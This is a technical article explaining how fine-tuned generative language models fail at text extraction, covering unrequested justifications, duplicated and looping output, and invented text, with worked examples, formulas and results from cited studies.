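# Failures of fine-tuned language models in text extraction: unrequested justifications, repetition and content not in the input

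## How a generative model extracts text, and three ways it goes wrong

Text extraction means returning the parts of a text that meet a stated criterion, in the text's own words. A lawyer may need the facts a court established in a long opinion, or a doctor may need the lines of a guideline that answer a question about a patient. Labelling is a related task that assigns each sentence or span (a continuous stretch of text) one of a fixed set of categories, such as "claim" or "not a claim". Labelling every sentence of an article in this way also extracts its claims, so two different kinds of language model can do the same job.

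The older kind, the token classifier, labels each token (a word or piece of a word) in the input and writes no text. A generative model, the kind behind today's chatbots, writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from its whole vocabulary. Developers often fine-tune such a model for extraction by training it further on passages paired with correct answers. The fine-tuned model can be very accurate, but it writes new text that should match parts of the passage and sometimes doesn't. It may explain its choices without being asked, write the same sentence several times, or return sentences that aren't in the passage.

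### A passage and its correct answer

*Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints* (2025) describes a corpus of political news from which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted 766 claims about British immigration policy, ranging from a few words to several sentences. The invented passage here is a much shorter example of the same kind of text.

1. Larkford town council will vote on 14 May on closing Mill Street to cars.
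2. The closure would ruin the shops that depend on passing trade.
3. About 4,000 vehicles use the street on a weekday.
4. The council published its plan in January and held two public meetings.
5. Cars make the street too dangerous for children walking to school.
6. A primary school stands at the northern end of the street.
7. The council should run a six-month trial before it decides.
8. The meeting begins at seven in the town hall.

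The model's task is to copy out the sentences that make a claim. Projects define a claim differently. The immigration study counted only statements that an article attributes to somebody. *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) counts any statement of a position, opinion or proposition that others can support or contest. Under this broader definition, the correct answer is sentences 2, 5 and 7. The rest report facts and arrangements. Sentence 3 might be used as evidence, which would make it a premise, but it takes no side.

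Three numbers usually summarise how well an answer did. Let $G$ be the set of correct sentences and $R$ the set that the model returned:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

A model that returned sentences 2 and 3 would have a precision of 1/2, because one of its two choices is right, and a recall of 1/3, because it found one claim out of three. Its F1 would be 0.4. Some researchers count characters instead of sentences, so a span with slightly wrong edges still gets partial credit. When there are several categories, macro-F1 is the average of their F1 scores.

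### Four ways to write the answer down

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) defines the desired output as a set of triples $(b_i, e_i, c_i)$, which give each span's start, end and category. A generative model returns a string of text, so other software has to recover the triples from it. Developers have settled on a few formats for that string.

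| Output design | Answer for the Larkford passage | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| List of copied sentences | Sentences 2, 5 and 7, one per line | 32 words |
| Whole text with tags | All eight sentences, with `<claim>` and `</claim>` around three of them | 87 words plus tags |
| JSON | `[{"text": "The closure would ruin…", "label": "claim"}, …]` | 32 words plus field names and punctuation |
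| Sentence numbers | 2, 5, 7 | Three numbers |

The simplest output format is a list. In one prompt, *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) instructs the model to copy every relevant complete sentence from the source exactly, put each on its own line, and not change, paraphrase or combine sentences. Software can then search the source for each line. An exact search fails if even one character differs, and if the same words appear more than once, it cannot determine which occurrence the model copied.

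A tagged copy avoids that ambiguity, since each claim stays in its place. Elguendouze and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to reproduce essays, election debates and web comments with tags around the claims and premises. This format requires the model to copy a lot of text, which can lower its score. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) prompted models, without fine-tuning them, to extract the phrases in a sentence that express emotion, once as a list and once as a marked-up copy. F1 was about 0.15 lower for the marked-up copy in models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, and about 0.2 lower in models of 70 billion or more. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gave zero to any copy that differed from the input.

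JSON, a notation for structured data, suits answers that go straight into another program. Software that runs language models can force the output to be well-formed JSON with permitted labels, but Semin and colleagues point out that this does not control the words inside the text field. Long answers can also exceed the length limit. *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry in a shared task on extracting claims from social media, reports that structured formats improved adherence to the instructions but often produced truncated, invalid JSON.

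A model that returns sentence numbers doesn't have to copy any text. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) numbered every line of a clinical guideline, asked the model which lines answered a question, and used ordinary software to fetch them. No invented sentence can reach the reader this way, because the model writes only numbers, but it can still choose the wrong ones. When *LaMSUM* (2024) asked for the best 50 of 100 numbered sentences, the models returned all the odd numbers or all the even ones, and the paper concluded that it is better to ask for the text itself. *SafeLLM* found instead that line numbers worked better than direct copying in both large and small models. The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement, since a question about drug doses picks out a few lines of a guideline, while a request for "the best half" of 100 sentences gives a model little basis for choosing.

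The numbers also need to be visible in the input. When Semin and colleagues asked models for character positions in unnumbered text, they got poor guesses, including positions outside the text. Printing the position before each word raised F1 by 24 to 52 percentage points on a name-finding task.

### What ties the output to the passage

A token classifier rests on an encoder, a network that turns each input token into a vector $h_i$, using the words on both sides of it. A small final layer converts the vector into probabilities for the possible labels:

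$$P(c_i \mid x) = \text{softmax}(W h_i + b)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and the softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The usual labels are B for the beginning of a span, I for inside and O for outside. The Larkford passage gets 87 labels if each word counts as one token. The classifier can put labels in the wrong places or miss a claim entirely, but it can't write a new sentence because it outputs only labels.

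A generative model has a different kind of output. Following the account in Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, the probability of an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is a product, with one factor for each token:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The input $x$ now holds the instruction as well as the passage, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer already written. At each step the network gives every token $w$ in its vocabulary $V$ a score $u_w$, and softmax does the rest:

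$$P(y_t = w \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{u_v}}$$

Because an exponential is never zero, every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability at every step, whether or not it occurs in the passage. The passage appears in the formula only as a condition that shifts the probabilities, usually by a large amount. For example, a good model that is halfway through copying sentence 2 puts nearly all the probability on the next word of that sentence.

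A model that copies each token with high accuracy can still make a mistake in a long passage, because copying takes many steps. For illustration, if a model copied each token correctly with probability 0.999 and errors were independent, it would copy 100 tokens without an error about 90% of the time. For 1,024 tokens, the longest stretch that Elguendouze and colleagues processed at once, the figure would be about 36%. Real errors cluster, so these figures are not a forecast, but a design that copies the whole text has more chances to go wrong than one that copies three sentences.

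When the answer is a label, a developer can limit which tokens the model may predict. Rebmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining*, trained generative models to answer yes-or-no questions about business processes and let them predict only the tokens "true" and "false". For tasks that needed a written-out answer, they allowed the whole vocabulary. A model that copies sentences can also predict any token, unless the developer adds constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a stated rule.

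Despite these problems, people choose generative models for extraction because they often do better than token classifiers. Elguendouze and colleagues trained both kinds on the same persuasive essays. Llama-3-8B, their best generative model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.893, and DeBERTa-v3, the better of two classifiers, reached 0.709. A scoring method that handles altered text differently lowers Llama-3's score to 0.845, which still leaves a wide gap. Llama-3 has roughly ninety times as many parameters as DeBERTa-v3, so the gap may partly reflect size rather than architecture. A generative model can also attempt a task from instructions alone, which helps when there isn't enough labelled text to train a classifier.

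### Fine-tuning, stopping and decoding

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a model that already predicts text well and shows it pairs of input $x$ and correct answer $y^*$. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more probable, by reducing this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

Rebmann and colleagues compute the loss only on the answer's tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the instruction or the passage. Many projects save memory with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to each layer (*LoRA*, 2021).

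This loss has no term for copying, so fine-tuning teaches a model to copy only in the sense that the correct answers happen to be copies. Suppose the model gives the sixth word of sentence 5, "dangerous", a probability of 0.6. The loss at that step is $-\log 0.6$, about 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 lies on other words from the passage or on "risky", which does not occur in it.

Training also differs from use. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even where its own predictions were wrong, a practice known as teacher forcing. In use, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Fine-tuning on clean answers therefore gives the model no examples of how to continue a list that already contains the same sentence twice.

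The model also stops by prediction. Its vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and it keeps generating text until it produces that token or reaches a length limit set by the developer. Developers normally put this token at the end of every training answer. When the model finishes a line of its list, the next token could be the end-of-sequence token, the first word of another sentence from the passage, the first word of a sentence it has already copied, or a word like "I" or "These", which might begin a remark.

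Decoding is the step that turns probabilities into an actual choice. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time:

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{w \in V} P(w \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. A setting called temperature divides every score by a number $\tau$ before the softmax. A small $\tau$ concentrates the probability on the leading candidates, which brings sampling closer to always choosing the most probable token. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the top word's probability rises from 0.44 at $\tau = 1$ to 0.95 at $\tau = 0.1$.

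A low temperature suits extraction because variety has no value in a copy. It removes errors caused by random sampling, but not those that occur because the wrong word is the most probable one. If the input contains "dangerous" but the model assigns "risky" a higher probability, greedy decoding will produce "risky" on every run. Elguendouze and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01, which is close to greedy decoding, and their models still altered some of the text.

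### A faulty answer

Suppose a fine-tuned model receives the Larkford passage and an instruction to copy out the sentences that make a claim and write nothing else. It returns five lines.

| Line | Output | Relation to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| A | The closure would ruin the shops that depend on passing trade. | Sentence 2 |
| B | The closure would ruin the shops that depend on passing trade. | Sentence 2 again |
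| C | Cars make the street too risky for children walking to school. | Sentence 5, with "risky" for "dangerous" |
| D | Residents of nearby streets would face heavier traffic. | No such sentence |
| E | I selected these sentences because each one expresses an opinion about the closure. | A remark about the answer |

Line E is an unrequested justification, which is text that explains, introduces or comments on the answer when only the answer was wanted. At the end of line D, the model generated the word "I" instead of the end-of-sequence token. Models that have not been fine-tuned for the task are known to do this too. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study in which models fill gaps in stories, found that open models often began with a phrase such as "Here is the answer", repeated the prompt, or added explanations. The researchers reviewed 400 outputs by hand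 to develop rules for extracting the answer.

Line B shows over-generation, a form of repetition in which the model returns an item more times than it occurs in the source. If a speech with a refrain contains the same claim twice, a faithful extraction of every occurrence would list it twice, but here sentence 2 occurs only once. If the model had kept writing it until it hit the length limit, the repetition would be a loop. Semin and colleagues give such loops as one reason some of their runs failed to produce valid JSON even when the software enforced the format.

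Lines C and D both contain content that is not in the input. A line is verbatim only if it matches a continuous stretch of the source character for character, and line C differs by one word. Line C happens to keep its meaning, but a one-word error can change it. In a debate transcript that Elguendouze and colleagues quote, the speaker promised "We will do what we do best", and the model copied this as "We will do what we did best", which turns a boast about the present into one about the past. Line D matches nothing in the source, but it is a plausible argument for somebody in Larkford to make, so a reader without the passage would have no reason to doubt it.

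The difference between lines C and D matters when cleaning up the output. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a project that extracts established facts from criminal-court opinions, observed occasional invented text, particularly around special characters and uncommon legal terms. The project added an alignment step, which matches the model's output to the most likely place in the source. Alignment could trace line C to sentence 5 and restore the right word. Line D has no counterpart in the source, but a lenient matching rule might still attach it to an unrelated sentence about the street.

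The answer also omits sentence 7. A token classifier could make this mistake just as easily, and it lowers recall. The score for the whole answer is less obvious because it depends on whether the scorer counts line B twice and accepts line C.

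## Justifications and other text that was not requested

Line E of the faulty Larkford answer explains why the model chose its sentences. A person can skip it, but a program that expects one extracted sentence per line will store it as if it came from the passage. Added text causes even more trouble in labelling, where the right answer is a word or two and the addition can be many times longer. Most of the measurements come from labelling and other tasks with short answers.

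### What models add

A model is told to label sentence 5 of the passage ("Cars make the street too dangerous for children walking to school") as "claim" or "not a claim" and to write nothing else. The correct output is the single word "claim".

| Form | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Here is the label: claim |
| Reason after the label | claim. The sentence takes a position that others could dispute. |
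| Comment | claim, although some readers might call this a fact |
| Refusal | I cannot judge this sentence without knowing more about the street. |
| Echo of the instruction | Label the sentence as "claim" or "not a claim". claim |
| Wrapper | The word "claim" inside a Markdown code fence (a line of three backticks above and below) |

Software can in principle recover the label from every output except the refusal. In some refusals, the stated reason is the task. For example, a model that had to annotate student essays output that the task was too complex.

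A justification is not an error if the developer wanted it. Some developers ask for a rationale in the prompt, and many recent models write their reasoning in a separate channel, which software removes before reading the answer. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an answer-only prompt that requires exactly one line containing the answer, forbids explanations and restatements, and uses a command to turn off the model's thinking mode. A developer who only needs a clean label can leave that mode on, as long as the program that reads the label never receives the reasoning.

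### How often they do it

In 2023, language models often added text that was not requested. Ni and Li (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Natural Language Generation Tasks*, told eleven models to leave out any additional notes and counted the outputs that still needed cleaning up. On one-sentence news summaries, none of ChatGPT's outputs did, compared with 30% for Vicuna and 82% for Dolly, both open models.

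A year later, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality Enhancement on the Basis of Diversity with Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on six labelling datasets. Before fine-tuning, it gave unexpected outputs for 14.6% of 1,066 film reviews, 14.9% of 376 product reviews and 12.5% of 1,821 items in a third set, all of which had to be marked positive or negative. After fine-tuning, it gave none on any of the six datasets.

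Those percentages overstate the amount of added text, because they also include labels outside the permitted set. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failures on the two-class datasets mainly to wrong categories. On a film-review dataset with five permitted labels, one of them "neutral", the same untuned model produced only 2 unexpected outputs in 2,210, so it may have called many of the two-class reviews neutral or mixed.

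The newest large count comes from *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026), which tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 with an instruction to return only JSON that fitted a detailed schema. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. Of these failures, 681 opened with a code fence and only 9 with prose. At most one had a remark after an unfenced JSON object, since that would have caused a parsing error and Verma recorded only one. These models had almost stopped adding prose around the answer, but some still put it in a code fence. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, produced 640 of the fences, including one on each of its 475 first attempts. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 produced the other 41, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced none, so fencing doesn't depend in any simple way on a model's age or size.

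Smaller open models still have more trouble. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct long hospital discharge notes and told it to report the patient's state after 30 days as exactly "0:alive" or "1:death". Their software could read 86.6% of the answers. When the same model judged whether a research abstract supported a claim, a task with much shorter inputs, the software could read 98.3%. The unreadable answers include failures of every kind, not only unrequested text.

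Compliance can be low for reasons other than added text. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry in a shared task on annotator disagreement, compliance ranged from 86.2% to 100%. The lowest figure came from a task that required probabilities for eleven classes, where noncompliant responses were usually valid JSON with numbers that didn't sum to 1. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a parser recovered the answer from 98.7% of 500 responses. It attributes nearly half of the failures to several contradictory answers and about a third to answers buried in very long text, but there were only six or seven failures in total.

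### Finding the answer and presenting it

An incorrect output may still contain the right answer. In *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, Pelgrom and Grahn (2025) separated such outputs from wrong answers in key-value extraction, where a model fills in named fields. They gave photographs of 3,000 Swedish receipts to GPT-4o and to ARIA, an open model. They then checked five fields, including the date and the total, and sorted the mistakes into three categories.

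| Category | What went wrong | GPT-4o | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | The model did not find the requested information | 138 | 4,124 |
| Presentation | The model found it but wrote it slightly wrong, for example reading an 8 as a 3 | 403 | 605 |
| Skewed training data | The model gave a plausible value that is not a misreading of the receipt | 103 | 129 |

Errors in presentation make up 63% of GPT-4o's mistakes, so repairing the values it writes could help a lot. Such repairs would barely help ARIA, because it often left the merchant's name and registration number blank.

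Pelgrom and Grahn also found that a similarity score could do much of the sorting. The Ratcliff/Obershelp score of two strings $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are their lengths and $M$ is the number of matching characters. To find $M$, the algorithm takes the longest stretch that the strings share and then repeats the search on either side of it. Every identification mistake scored below 60%, and every presentation mistake scored 60% or more.

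The cutoff works for misread characters, but it would misclassify a correct answer that comes with an unrequested justification. For example, the correct label "claim" and the output "claim: an opinion" share 5 characters and have a combined length of 22, so the score is 2 × 5/22, or 45%, and the output would be classed as a failure to find the answer. With a five-letter label, seven extra characters are enough to cause this. Software therefore has to remove the added text before measuring similarity.

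A labelling score can also depend mostly on how the model writes its answers. *AMELIA* (Savingy and Yun, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on whether sentences were for or against a topic, with equal numbers of each. Its F1 was 14% with instructions alone, 80% with one worked example per label and 95% after fine-tuning. A model that gave every sentence the same label would have a macro-F1 of 33%. The 14% score is well below that, which suggests that many answers could not be read as either label. The two examples probably taught the model how to write its answer, since they could hardly have taught it to recognise a stance.

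### Why the text appears

People often blame chat training for unrequested text, because developers usually fine-tune a model that has already learned to be a helpful assistant, and helpful replies tend to include introductions and reasons. *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, suggests nearly the opposite: a model with too little instruction tuning treats an instruction as more text to continue. It describes a model that adds a verbose explanation to a statistic despite an instruction to leave out commentary. Neither explanation comes with an experiment that isolates the cause.

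Ni and Li's comparison gives mixed evidence about the effect of chat training. Vicuna and FastChat-T5 were both trained on conversations that users had shared, but on a dialogue task 39% of Vicuna's outputs needed cleaning up, compared with 0.1% of FastChat-T5's. For Open-LLaMA, which had no chat training, the figure was 40%. Ni and Li suspect that FastChat-T5 benefited from its encoder, which processes the instruction separately from generating the answer. But the models also differed in size, and all received the same prompt layout, regardless of the layout used in their training.

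Changing the prompt template after fine-tuning is a suspected cause of unrequested text. The template is the fixed wording and markers that surround each instruction and its answer. During fine-tuning, a model learns to write a bare label at a particular point in the template. With a different template, it may return to the conversational replies it gave before fine-tuning. Savingy and Yun avoided this risk by keeping the same format for training and use, but they didn't test what happens when the formats differ. A prompt can also contain contradictory instructions. The receipt prompt included an instruction to output pure JSON, followed by one to think step by step.

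Training answers may also contain explanations. Suppose one in ten has an explanation after the label, and nothing in the input predicts which. The loss is lowest when the model gives a probability of 0.1 to continuing after the label. Greedy decoding would then always stop there, while sampling at temperature 1 would add an explanation about one time in ten. Research on image captioning offers indirect evidence that training on long answers makes models more likely to continue. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, models trained on longer captions often kept writing after they had covered the whole image, partly because training had lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token.

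The best-documented cause is a bookkeeping error in training. Examples in a batch must have equal length, so the software fills up the shorter ones with a padding token and leaves that token out of the loss:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log P(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)}{\sum_t m_t}, \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y^*_t \text{ is the padding token} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Many developers reuse the end-of-sequence token as padding. The software can't tell the two uses apart, so it also sets $m_t = 0$ for the real end of every answer. The effect is worse than a missing lesson. At each step that still counts, the loss changes with the score $u_w$ of a token $w$ as follows:

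$$\frac{\partial \left(-\log P(y^*_t)\right)}{\partial u_w} = P(w) - \mathbb{1}[w = y^*_t]$$

The last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other. For the end-of-sequence token, the result is positive at every step before the end, so training pushes its score down. Only the final step would push it up, but the mask has removed that step.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a guide to training summarisation models, warns that models trained without a separate padding token often continue without stopping. The guide's final model, trained with one, always learned to end its summaries. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) takes the same precaution for a labelling task. The lack of a separate token explains why a model keeps writing, but not what it writes. A chat model might begin to justify its answer, while another model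 might repeat the label.

A fault in the generation settings can produce much the same output. In the Hugging Face forum thread *P-tuned Phi-2 produces open ended, repeating, responses*, a user's model was supposed to label a customer's tweet but wrote "complaintaintcomplaintaint". The user had specified the end-of-sequence token in the model's configuration but hadn't passed it to the function that generates text, and passing it solved the problem. It makes sense to check this setting before retraining the model.

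### Whether justifications should go

The case for deleting a reason that follows a label is simple. A generative model writes from left to right, so the probability of a label $c$ followed by a reason $r$ is

$$P(c, r \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\, P(r \mid c, x)$$

If the model writes the label $c$ before the reason $r$, the label's probability given the input $x$ is $P(c \mid x)$, which does not depend on the reason. The model has already written "claim" when it writes "The sentence takes a position", so cutting the explanation does not change the label. If the model writes the reason first, the probability of the output is $P(r \mid x)\, P(c \mid r, x)$. The label now depends on the reason, so forbidding the reason could make the label worse.

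Forbidding an explanation in the prompt also differs from deleting it afterwards, because the prompt is part of $x$. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) had Google's MedGemma sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. One prompt requested a probability for every class and forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. Removing the sentence that forbade these raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on images from each of two sources.

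The 19-point drop may not be due entirely to the ban on commentary, since the same sentence also banned a chosen answer, which an ordinary labelling prompt asks for. Under the ban, the model sometimes returned nine zeros. For simple labels, there is also evidence that strict formats can help. In their review of earlier work, Sinhal and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison by Tam and colleagues in which strict formats harmed reasoning but mostly helped classification, including a medical diagnosis task. The safest design is to let the model reason before it gives the label and have the software discard everything except the label.

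Too much training can also destroy a model's ability to explain. In a preliminary experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained a language model only to classify, through an added output layer. After the eleventh pass through the training data, it produced almost no readable text. Two passes later, its answers were strings of fragments such as "Pom Pom". Agreement between its written answers and the classification layer had been falling since training began. The loss had no term for written text, so training did nothing to preserve the model's ability to produce it.

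Their remedy, CLSGen, gives the model two outputs and adds their losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{gen}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The first term trains the model to write an explanation and then a label, and the second trains the classification layer. Another language model wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that came with the correct label. On the 30-day task, 99.9% of the written answers were readable.

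These explanations cannot have influenced the classification layer's probability, because the layer works from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before any explanation exists. The layer's label and the written one can also disagree, so some patients would get a prediction from the layer and an explanation for the opposite outcome. Cohen's kappa between the two labels, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.61 on the 30-day task and 0.87 on the research abstracts.

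Ordinary fine-tuning on written labels is less extreme. Zeng and colleagues made one to three passes through their data, and Savingy and Yun made two. Even so, if a model always outputs only a label, we can't tell from that whether it can still explain one.

### Delimiters, stop strings and truncation

Answer delimiters are markers around the answer that tell the software what to keep. Savingy and Yun put the same marker before and after the label in both the prompt and the training format, so the software can ignore an introduction before the label or a justification after it. The method fails if the model leaves out the closing marker or puts its justification between the markers. A repeated instruction is harder to handle because it contains a pair of markers with a placeholder between them. Software that reads the first pair will return the placeholder. Reading the last pair avoids this,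 but returns the wrong text if the model goes on to invent another example.

A stop string ends generation as soon as the model writes it. A line break is a common choice for labels, and it also saves the tokens that a justification on later lines would use. It doesn't prevent a justification on the same line as the label. If the model starts with "Here is the label:" and a line break, generation ends before the label appears. In sentence extraction, where each sentence has its own line, a line-break stop string would return only sentence 2 of the Larkford passage and lose the other claims.

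Cutting the finished output after its first line has the same weaknesses, though the developer can still go back to the full text. Ni and Li used a more careful rule for outputs of several lines, keeping the first line with at least 16 characters. That suits summaries because it skips short openings. But if a model writes "claim" on one line and "The sentence takes a position that others could dispute" on the next, the rule discards the label and keeps the justification. It would also keep "Here is the label:", which has 18 characters.

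Removing a code fence discards no content, but it made only 48% of the fenced outputs that Verma collected valid. Most of the others contained text that exceeded a length limit, and the original error message had covered only the failure to parse. Stronger instructions may prevent some fences. Haiku 4.5 added one in 49% of attempts with the standard prompt, 34% with a more forceful one and 25% with examples, although the three sets of attempts covered different mixes of questions and the last two sets were small.

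Some developers search the whole output for a permitted label instead. As *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) points out, extra text can only make such a match more likely, so this method never penalises a justification. It can also match more than one label. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), Llama 2 13B had to label behaviour "good" or "bad" and often added long explanations that used both words, so the software could not determine which was the answer. With the Larkford labels, a search for "claim" also matches "not a claim". Unless a schema constraint limits the model to the permitted labels, the software should accept an answer only if the trimmed output is exactly one of them, and should count everything else as a failure.

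## Repetition, and why the usual cures can damage copying

A model that has copied sentence 2 of the Larkford passage may copy it again, and after a few copies it may write nothing else until it reaches the length limit. Developers often respond with a decoding setting that makes repeated words less likely. But in extraction, every correct word already appears in the passage, so this setting can also stop the model from copying accurately.

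### Duplicates, collapsed lists and loops

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated item | The output contains the same item more than once | Sentence 2 on two lines |
| Over-generation | The output contains an item more often than the source does | Sentence 2 on two lines, although the passage contains it once |
| List collapse | The list keeps its format, but its entries converge on one answer | "48. Volans; 49. Volans; 50. Volans" |
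| Loop | The repetition sustains itself until the output limit | Sentence 2 on every line to the end |

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, to name the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, and the other 41 were all Volans.

A duplicated item is not always an error, because the source may contain it more than once. If item $i$ occurs $s_i$ times in the source and $r_i$ times in the output, the number of surplus copies is

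$$E = \sum_i \max(0,\; r_i - s_i)$$

If a text mentions a gene 7 times and the model returns it 41 times, 34 of the copies are surplus, or 40 if the task is to list each gene once.

Software that deletes every repeated line suits the second task but removes true repetitions in the first. It also can't restore text the model never reached. If a model repeats sentence 2 until it runs out of space, deleting the copies leaves one correct claim, and sentences 5 and 7 are still missing.

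Automatic checks for repetition can similarly treat correct copying as an error. Lazaridis and colleagues count a list as collapsed when at least four consecutive lines have the same content, ignoring the numbering. They count an output as a tight loop when it ends with a stretch of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times in a row. These rules work for lists of constellations, but they don't compare the output with a source text. In extraction, the first rule would flag a correct copy of a table column that has the same entry in four consecutive rows.

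### How repetition reinforces itself

A language model predicts the next token partly from patterns in the text so far. Each extra copy of a sentence strengthens the pattern, which makes another copy more likely. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, express the survival of a loop as a product. Let $Q_j$ be the probability that a model completes another copy after it has written $j$ of them. Starting from $k$ copies, the probability of at least $m$ more is

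$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more}) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j$$

Two invented cases show how much a rising chance of repetition matters. The chance of another copy stays at 0.5 in the first case, while in the second it starts at 0.5 and the chance of stopping halves after every copy.

| Further copies in a row | Chance stays at 0.5 | Chance rises: 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
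| 3 | 12.5% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 28.9% |
| Without end | 0% | 28.9% |

If the chance of writing another copy rises with each repetition, a loop that continues past the first few copies will almost certainly never end, whereas with a constant chance the model writes one further copy on average.

A loop can be certain to end even if each copy makes another more likely. Chen and Wang prove that, if the model can always leave a loop, the loop can last forever only if the chances of escape, $1 - Q_j$, add up to a finite number. In the table, they add up to 1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on). If the chance of another copy rose more slowly, as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the chances of escape would add up without limit. The loop would then always end eventually, though the probability of at least ten further copies would still be 1/11, or about 9%.

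Chen and Wang placed up to 200 copies of a sentence in the input of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and recorded the probability of each next token. The log-odds of continuing the repetition (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of continuing to the probability of not continuing) rose steeply over the first few copies. After 200 copies, the median was between 6 (a probability of 99.75%) and 18, depending on the model.

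Because a sentence has many tokens, the model has many chances to leave the loop during each copy. After 200 copies, the median chance of leaving per copy ranged from about 10% for Llama-3.2-3B to less than 0.02% for Qwen3-8B. At the lower rate, a model would write several thousand more copies on average, far beyond any normal output limit.

Common decoding settings can make escape from a loop impossible. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold $p$ and discards the rest. With $p = 0.9$, once the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only candidate left. When this holds for every token in the sentence, the model is locked into the loop. Under this setting, 71% to 100% of the repeated texts were locked throughout the last ten copies, depending on the model, compared with none without top-p.

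Greedy decoding locks into a loop even more easily, since the loop's next token only has to be the most probable one. A low temperature therefore makes loops harder to leave, although it also reduces random copying errors in extraction. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 before applying top-p reduces the locking threshold from 0.9 to about 0.82.

Turning off top-p helps little if the temperature stays low. Chen and Wang ran Qwen3-4B 360 times on prompts for structured output, such as JSON, tables and lists. With the developer's recommended settings, 59 runs looped until they reached the output limit. Keeping the temperature at 0.6 but discarding no tokens reduced the number to 53. At temperature 1, it fell to 24, but a higher temperature also makes the model more likely to miscopy a word.

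The output format also affects how often models loop. With the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of the structured runs and none of the prose runs, and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% and 7%, respectively. Extraction usually calls for a list or JSON, so it belongs to the riskier, structured group.

### Where the repetition comes from

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues but not why it starts. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that repetition has no single root cause.

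Repetitive training text probably contributes to repetitive output. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between the two. When they kept the model from attending to repeated words during training, its output became less repetitive, so the link is probably causal. The same may apply to fine-tuning, where a carelessly built dataset could include answers that list a sentence twice.

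The training objective is another suspect. Standard training maximises the likelihood of correct text, and teacher forcing means that the model never has to recover from its own repeated lines. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a term to the loss that lowers the probability of earlier tokens:

$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - P(c \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

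Here $C_t$ contains the tokens that have already appeared, except the correct next one. This exception matters for extraction because the term never penalises a word the model should copy. Adding the term reduced repetition, which is evidence that the objective contributes to it.

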